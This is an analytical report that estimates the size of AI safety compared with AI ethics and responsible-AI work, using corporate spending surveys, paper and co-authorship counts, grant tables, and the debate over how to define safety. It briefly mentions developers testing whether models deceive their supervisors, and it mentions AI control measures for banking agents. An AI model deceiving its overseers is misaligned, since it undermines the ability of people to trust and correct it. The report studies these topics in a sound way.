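McKinsey thinks companies are moving away from compliance as their main motive for responsible-AI work, partly because some regulations have lost influence, but the evidence for this is thin. The share of organizations reporting that the GDPR influenced them fell from 65% to 60%, but the share for the AI Act rose by two percentage points, and more organizations than before reported being influenced by at least one rule or standard.

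Companies incur costs from the AI Act well before its deadlines. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring, which the Act treats as high-risk, has to prepare for duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. It first has to search the whole company for systems that might count as high-risk, and it pays for this inventory even if most of the systems turn out to be exempt.

The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The McKinsey survey ended six months before the postponement took effect, so some respondents may have planned for earlier dates.

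The delay will probably postpone more spending than it cancels. For example, a bank that had budgeted $12 million for 2026 could now spend half that year and half in 2027, so an estimate for 2026 based on the old plan would be twice the actual amount. The bank would still do other work to comply with the GDPR and its own country's lending laws.

### How much of the work is research

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) found that nearly 90% of companies with at least one AI patent published no peer-reviewed papers on responsible AI from 2010 to 2022. They identified work on the ethical and social implications of AI using both a trained classifier and a keyword search. Among companies that had published any AI research, 11.2% did what the researchers considered substantive work on responsible AI.

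The 90% is a share of all companies with AI patents, including any that publish no AI research, while the 11.2% is a share only of companies that publish some.

Ahmed and colleagues found that companies dominated conventional AI conferences but had only a limited presence at responsible-AI conferences, and that company patents rarely cited responsible-AI research. But the study's data end in 2022 and leave out the blog posts and unreviewed papers in which AI developers publish much of their safety work.

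*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence on the leading developers. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "privacy" and "bias", then used a language model to check the matches and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, privacy and security, and ethics and bias.

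This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The count is broad because it includes fairness, privacy and explainability. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Company papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues' claim that only academics now give ethics and bias any attention is probably too strong. Their chart of paper numbers leaves out any category in which an institution had fewer than ten papers, so a company with nine ethics papers would appear to have none. Each paper also has only one category, so a paper on reducing bias through alignment training could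 easily be counted under alignment.

A broad definition of AI safety adds relatively few papers on ethics and bias to the count of research published by the leading developers. It might add many more to a university's count.

By a rough calculation, spending on published research is small compared with overall corporate spending. The 383 company papers appeared over five and a quarter years, or about 73 a year. If each cost $1 million, an invented figure, the five companies would have spent $73 million a year on them, about 1% of the $7.1 billion estimate. The real share could be several times higher and still be small, because some experiments on advanced models cost far more than $1 million and companies keep some research private.

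### A developer's safety team and a bank's compliance office

The survey's largest revenue group combines companies that build advanced AI with companies that mostly use it. The ten largest companies on the list Sina Finance published include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, as well as Walmart, the health insurer UnitedHealth and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Each could report a $30 million responsible-AI budget, but the money would pay for very different work.

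Before a developer releases a language model, its safety team might test whether the model deceives the people supervising it or gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the team finds a problem, the developer can retrain the model or hold it back, and the decision affects everyone who would have used it.

A bank later buys access to the model for its customer-service chatbot. The bank's compliance office checks whether the chatbot invents interest rates, reveals account details or treats some groups of customers worse than others. It also reviews the contract and keeps records for regulators. This work can prevent harm to customers, but the bank can't retrain the model and probably won't publish its findings.

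A narrow count of AI safety would include the developer's team and leave out nearly all of the bank's office. The exception is work on AI agents, which can resemble research on AI control. For example, if the bank lets an agent move money between accounts, it may limit the size of each transfer and require a person to approve anything unusual.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating or filtering AI output in their collection, so a paper count misses most of the work on such practical safeguards. The spending survey would include the cost of the bank's filters, but it reports a single total for the whole program, with no separate amounts for safety, fairness, privacy or legal work.

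## Grants from foundations and governments

AI safety funders expect to commit between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion in 2026, while the main grant programs for AI ethics and public-interest AI total about $110 million a year. Grants are easier to compare across the two fields than corporate responsible-AI budgets because a grant usually has a named recipient and a stated purpose. The comparison is still rough because several of the largest sums are pledges and some funders support both kinds of work.

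### Grants for AI safety

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

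The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the online grant platform Manifund, lists 13 funders as of November 1, 2026. The table uses its numbers, except for two 2025 figures. For Coefficient Giving, the table uses the funder's own figure of $351 million instead of Manifund's $409 million, which includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, the table lowers $35 million to $30 million because AI made up 86% of its grants, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

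| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $30 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
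| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| **Total** | **$503 million** | **$1,852 million** |

The 2026 column is much less certain than the 2025 one. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare, and Astralis had raised just over $60 million by August. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but had not published a list of them by November. Using $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $60 million for Astralis, and the 2025 amounts for Longview and Macroscopic gives a cautious total of about $1.48 billion.

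The compiler's $40 million figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, but Manifund's grant database, another of the compiler's sources, estimates $25 million for the same year. Manifund's *Trace*, the methods page, calls the database's totals best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

Some money also appears twice in the table, because Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and Manifund pass on money from other funders. Leaving out all three would lower the 2026 total by $64 million, or 3.5%.

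Multi-year grants cause a larger problem. Coefficient Giving committed more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants add more than $138 million to the total for new commitments but pay for only about $58 million of work a year (70 ÷ 2 + 68 ÷ 3). Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organization called Resolution, has no published term.

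Manifund found $287 million for 2026 in Coefficient Giving's public grant lists for the two relevant funds, less than a third of what the funder expects to commit. The lists omitted both the Resolution and Redwood grants.

### What the safety total leaves out

The biggest omission from grant lists is AI companies' spending on their own safety research, such as the salaries of Anthropic's safety researchers and the computing power they use. If leading developers together employed 500 safety researchers at a yearly cost of $1 million each (both figures are invented), that would add $500 million a year, as much as all the grants in the table for 2025.

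The table also has no government funders. Manifund mentions two public programs in its notes:

- The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and two funders already in the table, so adding the full amount would count some money twice.
- AI Forge, a joint program of two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), pays for university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Awards in its current round are about $1.5 million each for one year.

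At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the whole Alignment Project would add about $35 million, or 2% of the 2026 total. NVIDIA has separately promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for research on the safety and security of AI agents in the UK.

### Grants for ethics and public-interest AI

The largest program in this area is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla. It has committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The money is for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security, a category that includes driverless cars and automated lending decisions.

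Only part of the $500 million will go through a common fund, and the foundations will award the rest themselves as grants that fit the coalition's aims. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from the common fund: $500,000 each to ten organizations and $3 million for a project that gives communities a say in how AI is used. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community projects in education, labor and the arts. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* adds $10 million of the foundation's own grants. These announcements total about $28 million, well short of $100 million, although other members may have made grants that nobody has added up.

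Much of this work is broader than AI ethics research, so counting the whole $500 million as ethics funding gives a high estimate. The AI Now Institute will use its grant to study accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government, which is clearly AI ethics research. But the Pulitzer Center will train journalists to report on AI, and Kinfolk Tech works on art, technology and memory.

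An earlier commitment is harder to use in an estimate. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* lists purposes including protecting democratic rights, empowering workers and holding AI companies accountable for bias, but gives no period for the funding. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, the members were "already investing" the money, so at least some of it was not new.

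The commitment's yearly amount can't be calculated without knowing the period it covers. It would be $40 million a year over five years, or about $67 million a year over three. Six of the ten foundations later joined Humanity AI, so adding the two pledges could count some grants twice.

Government programs are smaller, and one of the best known has ended. NSF and Amazon each planned to spend about $10 million over three years on research into fairness in AI, an NSF official said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Together, that is about $6.7 million a year, for projects that NSF alone chose.

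The call for proposals from NSF (2021) offered between $600,000 and $1 million per project for up to three years. NSF reported that the final round, in 2022, provided up to $9.5 million for 13 projects, including work on speech recognition for more kinds of speakers and on risk scores in juvenile justice. NSF has since archived the program, so it is making no new grants in 2026.

Definitions affect estimates of funding as well as counts of papers. ETO would count much of the research these grants support as AI safety. NSF told applicants with ideas about differential privacy to try its cybersecurity program, so even this fairness program's total leaves out some related work.

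The British government funds Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a research network, through its research agency, UKRI. Sources differ on the network's budget and duration. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes a four-year, £31 million program, with another £4 million from UKRI to support its projects. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives £31 million over five years, and RAI UK now gives £35 million, which probably includes the extra £4 million. Combining these totals and durations gives a range of £6.2 million (31 ÷ 5) to £8.75 million (35 ÷ 4) a year, or roughly $8 million to $11 million.

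Its three largest projects, at about £3.5 million each, study AI in law enforcement, the limits of language models in medicine and law, and ways for people without technical training to audit AI systems.

| Program | Stated amount | Amount per year | Used for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2023 joint commitment | more than $200 million, no period | unknown | $0 |
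| NSF and Amazon | about $20 million over three years | $6.7 million | $0 |
| Responsible AI UK | £31–35 million over four or five years | $8–11 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | | | **$110 million** |

### Grants that cover both

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the largest item that is hard to classify. Its "AI resilience" program covers the safety of AI models and defenses against biological and computer attacks, but also AI's effects on young people. Without a list of grants, nobody outside the foundation can tell how much goes to each area.

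SFF recommended $8 million in grants through the "Fairness Track" of its 2026 round. The name alone doesn't show whether the grants concern algorithmic fairness, so this money also belongs in the mixed group.

Some smaller grants involve both AI ethics and AI safety. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 for meetings of scientists on reducing AI risks, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. RAI UK (2025) reports that its researchers contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, though its chief executive's contribution focused on sustainability. The AI Now Institute is in the 2025 count of people working on AI safety, but its Humanity AI grant counts here as ethics funding. None of these is large enough to affect the comparison.

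Another program fits neither field. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that want to explore how AI could help with local services, culture or journalism, and its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes an earlier round of the same size. A food bank that uses such a grant to try out a chatbot isn't studying fairness or preventing a catastrophe, but a loose definition of "AI for the public good" would include its project.

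### The yearly comparison

The mixed group totals $258 million, which leaves $1,594 million for AI safety alone. The table shows the results of counting the mixed money on one side, on the other, or half on each.

The first ratio compares all the safety money committed in 2026 with one year's worth of ethics money. This favors safety because it counts multi-year safety grants in full. The second ratio assumes that funders pay half of each safety or mixed grant in the year they award it and half the next year. Payments in 2026 are then ($1,594 million + $503 million) ÷ 2, or about $1,049 million, for safety alone and $129 million for mixed grants.

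| Where the mixed money goes | Safety to ethics, new commitments | Safety to ethics, spread over two years |
|---|---|---|
| All to safety | $1,852 million to $110 million (17 to 1) | $1,178 million to $110 million (11 to 1) |
| Half to each | $1,723 million to $239 million (7 to 1) | $1,113 million to $175 million (6 to 1) |
| All to ethics | $1,594 million to $368 million (4 to 1) | $1,049 million to $239 million (4 to 1) |

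AI safety receives more grant money than AI ethics in every version of the estimate. Using the cautious 2026 total of $1.48 billion for safety lowers the highest ratio of safety to ethics grants from 17 to about 13. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's community grants and $40 million a year from the 2023 commitment as ethics funding lowers the lowest ratio to about 3. If Humanity AI's members gave only the $28 million they have announced, the highest ratio would rise to nearly 50.

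Grants alone don't make a broad count orders of magnitude larger than a narrow one. Including the ethics programs raises the safety total by 6% if all the mixed money already counts as safety, and by about 30% under the assumptions most favorable to ethics. Ethics grants would have to reach almost $17 billion a year to make the broad total ten times the narrow one. Humanity AI provides 0.6% of that amount.

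The ethics total is probably too low, since it covers only a few large programs and isn't based on a list like Manifund's. Foundations make many grants outside these coalitions, and other governments fund research on fairness and privacy. But even if the true figure were $330 million, three times as high, it would add only 18% to the safety total. Corporate responsible-AI programs, at an estimated $7 billion or more, could change the total far more than these grants.

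Safety's lead was smaller in 2024. That year, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million, SFF committed $41 million, and Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund together added at most about $36 million. The total from these four of the main funders was therefore at most about $245 million. If the foundations behind the 2023 commitment spent their $200 million in a single year, ethics grants, including Responsible AI UK, nearly equaled the safety total. If they spread it over five years, safety grants were about five times as large.

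## How far the two research communities overlap

A total that adds AI ethics to AI safety counts some work twice, because some papers and people belong to both fields. At the main AI conferences, about one relevant paper in ten uses terms from both, and about half of the researchers with more than one such paper have used both sets of terms. The rule for combining two counts is:

combined size = safety + ethics − both

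Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 conference papers, of which 3,483 contain safety keywords, 3,568 contain ethics keywords, and 609 contain both. Adding the safety and ethics figures counts those 609 papers twice and gives 7,051 instead of 6,442. Someone who didn't know the overlap could say only that the total was between 3,568 (if every safety paper was also an ethics paper) and 7,051 (if none was).

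The overlap also depends on definitions. ETO treats most technical work on bias as safety research, so its count would overlap with a count of fairness articles even if the two groups of researchers had no contact. For example, if ETO's 45,000 safety articles already included 7,000 of a hypothetical 10,000 fairness articles, the combined total would be 48,000, not 55,000.

### Shared papers and shared authors

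Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve venues. They searched for 216 keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics, and kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left the 6,442. Each of these got a score:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

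A paper's score runs from 0 (purely ethics) to 1 (purely safety), with mixed papers in between. An author's score combines the scores of all their papers in the collection. The column for authors with one paper is calculated by subtraction.

| | Papers | All authors | Authors with one paper | Authors with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 9,634 | 8,401 | 1,233 |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 7,264 | 6,261 | 1,003 |
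| Mixed | 609 | 3,792 | 1,464 | 2,328 |
| **Total** | **6,442** | **20,690** | **16,126** | **4,564** |
| Mixed share | 9.5% | 18.3% | 9.1% | 51.0% |

Authors with two or more papers are much more likely to be mixed, partly because every extra paper is another chance to use a term from the other field. If researchers picked their topics at random, an author with two papers would have about a 20% chance of being purely safety (0.446²) and a 21% chance of being purely ethics (0.459²). The other 59% would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with three or more papers. The actual figure is lower, at 51%, so researchers tend to stay in one field. But the label is a poor measure of how they divide their time, since someone with twenty safety papers and one ethics paper is also mixed.

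The labels are rough because they rest on keywords. "Validation" and "testing" are on the safety list, so a fairness audit that mentions either word could count as mixed even if it has nothing to do with advanced AI. The phrase "AI transparency" might match both lists, because it is a safety keyword and contains the ethics keyword "transparency". A paper could also be wrongly left out of the mixed group, for example if it studies how toxicity filters harm some users but contains only ethics terms.

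Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labeled by hand. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. The model also assigned a field to each paper it kept, but they used the keyword scores to label papers as safety, ethics or mixed. A wrong label changes the size of each field and of the overlap, but not the combined total of 6,442.

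Silva assigned each paper to only one class, so the totals of 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers (6,408 combined) can't measure overlap directly. But Silva also recorded the vocabulary each abstract used for harm, and 8.8% of the safety papers used ethics vocabulary. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 17% of the papers with safety keywords also had ethics keywords. Their broader definition of safety may explain some of the difference.

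The two fields share general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where about two-thirds of the ethics papers and 97% of the safety papers in Silva's study appeared. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

### What the 83.1% figure measures

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to work with others from their own group, in a network that links any two people who have written a paper together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links were within one group. Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

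That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a network in which 51% of the authors are mixed. The separate figures for the two groups also look odd at first, because both are lower than the overall figure: 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. An average couldn't be higher than both of its parts, but the 83.1% isn't an average. All three figures fit a network in which, out of every 1,000 links, 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join one of each:

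- overall: (469 + 362) ÷ 1,000 = 83.1%
- safety: 469 ÷ (469 + 169) = 73.5%
- ethics: 362 ÷ (362 + 169) = 68.2%

The 169 cross-group links count against both safety and ethics, but only once in the overall figure, so the overall figure comes out higher.

This calculation has no category for mixed authors. But by Roytburg and Miller's definitions, every cross-group link must involve at least one. A paper written by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would be in both of their records, and it can't be purely about safety and purely about ethics at once. Roytburg and Miller probably put each mixed author in the group closer to that author's score, although they don't describe this step. If so, a link between two "safety" authors may join two people who have both written about fairness, and the 83.1% measures how often people collaborate with others who lean the same way.

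A homophily figure also needs to be compared with the share of same-group links expected from random mixing, as *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) does for race and gender in computer-science co-authorship. In Roytburg and Miller's network, safety authors make up about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors about 45%. Random mixing would therefore give homophily of about 51% (0.55² + 0.45²), well below the observed 83.1%.

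Some of that difference comes from the method. When two people write a safety paper together, it raises both of their safety scores, so they are more likely to end up in the same group. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the finished labels among the authors 1,000 times, but this doesn't remove the effect, because the real labels are partly based on the joint papers.

They also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%. Of the links that involved a safety paper, 46.5% led to another safety paper and the rest led to an ethics paper. A few prolific people could account for many of the links between the two fields, since someone with ten papers in each creates 100 of them. Even so, the same names often appear on both kinds of paper.

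### How the groups connect

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers. Their results table instead gives a figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 228 people, are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. A shortest path is the shortest chain of co-authorships linking two people.

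Shuffling the labels lowers this figure only slightly, from 88.1% to 86.4%. Most paths between almost any two groups in this network would therefore pass through well-connected people. The result is weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is unusually fragile.

The distances between researchers also suggest a modest separation. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

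Clusters also form within a single field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary analysis by social-science PhD students, maps the 1,815 authors of 200 AI safety papers. University and company researchers form distinct clusters, but more than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. The students chose the papers by hand, and readers pointed out that many papers from fellowship programs might be missing. The map is still a reason to be cautious about treating separate clusters as separate fields, because few people would divide university and company safety researchers that way.

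### Papers that discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields, rather than whom they coauthor papers with. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model score each one from 1 to 4 for engagement and for integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the two fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high.

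| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Of the 3,536 papers whose full text was available, 95.4% were classed as disengaged. The figure is high partly because the scoring rules are strict. A safety paper that also covers fairness gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses AI ethics as a field. A technical paper that combines a fairness measure with a robustness method doesn't count as integrated unless it connects them as concerns of the two fields. Most technical papers don't discuss how their field relates to its neighbors, so a high figure would be likely for many pairs of research areas, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't report a figure for any other pair.

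Simple references to the other field are much more common. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to it at least once, but most do so only in passing.

The scores involve a good deal of judgment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also scored 272 of the papers, and at first their scores agreed only modestly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

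Shared subjects are far more common than the 95.4% suggests. One of the researchers also labeled each paper with up to three risks and up to three remedies from lists for each field. Among the disengaged papers, 17% of the labels on ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those on safety papers came from the ethics list. No second person checked the labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared concerns in three areas in particular:

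- **Transparency.** Both fields want people to understand how AI systems reach their outputs. Ethics researchers study explanations that are missing or that people can't act on, while safety researchers more often work on interpretability.
- **Reproducibility.** Both fields study flawed benchmarks, such as tests whose questions have leaked into a model's training data. Ethics researchers are more concerned with what this means for fairness, and safety researchers with whether it hides poor performance or dangerous abilities.
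- **Governance.** Both fields see weak international coordination as a risk. Ethics researchers put more weight on who is liable for harm, and safety researchers on keeping systems reliable throughout their use.

Papers that engage with the other field are more often about values. About a quarter of the critical-bridging papers cover learning what people want and building it into a system, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. About a fifth of the disengaged papers offer a method for resisting adversarial attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers does.

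The two collections are almost the same size only because of where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched, so the figures don't measure the relative size of the fields. Adding a third ethics conference or leaving out ten of the 35 safety laboratories would have changed the ratio. Silva, who applied the same definitions to every paper from ten conferences, found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

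The collections can't show how many papers belong to both fields either, because each paper is in only one collection. A safety paper presented at an ethics conference is in the ethics collection.

### What separate co-authorship means for a total

When two groups rarely write together, few papers belong to both, so adding their paper counts causes little double counting. Counts of people need a larger correction. The table applies the formula to Roytburg and Miller's data, as if someone had counted each field separately and added the results.

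| | Safety + ethics | Counted twice | Correct total | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,051 | 609 | 6,442 | 9% |
| All authors | 24,482 | 3,792 | 20,690 | 15% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 6,892 | 2,328 | 4,564 | 34% |

These percentages apply only to this collection and its keywords, but they suggest that counting every established researcher who has worked on either subject could produce a total that is much too high.

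A survey that asks people what they work on could have the same problem. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*, and 77 identified with more than one research area. The areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research, so the result doesn't directly measure overlap between safety and ethics. They also recruited mainly through a conference for both communities, which probably attracts people with broad interests. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines.

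Estimates in full-time equivalents avoid double counting if the estimator divides each person's time between the fields. Someone who spends half the week on alignment and half on fairness adds 0.5 to each field and 1 to the total. Adding separate headcounts of the two fields would count that person twice.

Two groups that rarely write papers together may still study the same things. A safety laboratory and a fairness laboratory could independently discover that the same benchmark is flawed. Both papers would belong in a combined total, with no double-counting to subtract. Frequent co-authorship wouldn't make two groups one field either. Statisticians often write papers with doctors, but statistics and medicine are still separate fields.

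## Whether ethics and responsible-AI work should be counted as AI safety

Whether AI ethics and responsible-AI work belong in a count of the AI safety field depends on what "safety" should cover and what the count is for. Some researchers want a single field for every harm AI causes. Others want separate names, either because they don't want work on extinction risk to be diluted or because they think talk of extinction is itself harmful.

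### The case for one field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the fullest case for treating AI ethics and AI safety as a single field. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on both biased loan decisions and biological weapons. They prefer this to a definition they find in much of the safety community, which limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems.

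They first argue that the same research applies to both kinds of harm. Most technical safety researchers experiment on existing models, and methods such as adversarial testing work in much the same way for any danger. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text.

The second argument is that a research community that chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent should prevent more harm overall than one that considers only projects on catastrophic harm. The second community would pass over a cheap and effective remedy for biased lending, for example. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about gatekeeping. Two researchers could run nearly identical experiments on a current model, and only the one who added a passage about future systems could call the work safety research.

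One objection is that work on catastrophic risk would lose priority in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, since a community that judges projects on their merits will still put it first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm.

That answer depends on a community with a broad definition judging projects on their merits. It might just as easily favor the harms that are simplest to measure or have the most political support. Judging on merit also requires knowing how much work each harm already gets. If 95 of 100 researchers study bias and five study loss of control, a funder needs both numbers, not just the total. So even someone who accepts the argument for one field has a good reason to publish separate counts.

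The definition also excludes some work on ethics and responsible AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out much of the work on whether those who use AI hold power legitimately, and they doubt that all fairness research is about reducing harm. Algorithmic recourse, which helps people understand and challenge a decision such as a refused loan, can also fall outside the definition, because its aim may be to give the applicant an explanation rather than to improve the system. The definition applies only to research projects, so their argument doesn't support counting software sales or compliance staff, such as a bank employee who keeps an inventory of AI systems, as part of the field.

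In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that perform badly because some of their training data was mislabeled. The few papers that discussed existential risk directly were in the smallest of the eight groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that treating AI safety as a project about existential risk shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the forecasts of extinction.

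The review's search method explains part of this result. The review searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. "Robust" is an everyday term in statistics, so the search was bound to return papers on noisy data. No search term referred to fairness or bias. The review left out forum posts and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, and its search ended in November 2023. It is good evidence that many engineers use "safety" for ordinary system failures, but it gives little reason to count fairness research as AI safety.

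In their later comparison of the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. AI writing tools that make all papers sound similar may explain some of this. They want the two fields to work together but kept the papers in two separate collections, and they call the distinction practically useful.

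### The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants one name for the effort to keep AI from killing everyone and another for the effort to make banks' AI lend fairly. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks," Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. The difference affects how people work on them, because a bank can correct a biased model and compensate the applicants it refused, while researchers have to find a fault that could cause extinction before it does any harm.

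Albergotti, a technology journalist, argues that a broader mandate would distract an organization from safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, would have less attention for accidents if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee feared that combining bioweapons with content moderation under one name would make AI safety look partisan.

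These reasons for dividing responsibility apply less directly to a count, since a statistician can add up the staff of several agencies without merging them. The work is also harder to separate than the agencies are, because the same team may test a language model for both biased answers and weapons advice.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academic researchers and company trust-and-safety teams had always defined AI safety broadly, and that the British government was the one trying to narrow it. Yudkowsky said that most people who work on AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk, and that they may be broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

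At least some of the broadening came from people worried about extinction. In the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute recalls that they adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. They later popularized "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" had become too diluted. This is one insider's memory, but it fits the practical agenda of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

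#### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the widening of AI safety using a term from psychology. Concept creep is the gradual expansion of an idea about harm, either horizontally to new kinds of harm or vertically to milder cases. For example, "bullying" expanded horizontally when it came to include online abuse, and vertically when it came to include a single unkind act.

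Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. In this discipline, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that AI safety has crept beyond this definition, horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and vertically to include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

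Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as horizontal creep, the extension of safety to new kinds of harm. Their argument therefore doesn't favor a narrow count, and they decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. The classification is debatable, because death is the most traditional safety concern and extinction is death on the largest scale. The new elements are mainly the cause (a system with its own goals) and the lack of an accident record from which to estimate the probability. The loss of human autonomy, which they include under existential risk, is a better example of a new kind of harm.

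Fairness looks like a late addition to AI safety if the field's history starts with Yudkowsky's early writing. Nelson starts with trust-and-safety teams, and so sees the focus on extinction as the newer development.

Concept creep can also make a field seem to grow when the number of researchers has not changed. Suppose 200 people studied robustness and 300 studied bias in both 2022 and 2025. Someone who counts only the robustness researchers in 2022 but both groups in 2025 will report a rise from 200 to 500. Estimates from different years need to use the same definition of the field to be comparable.

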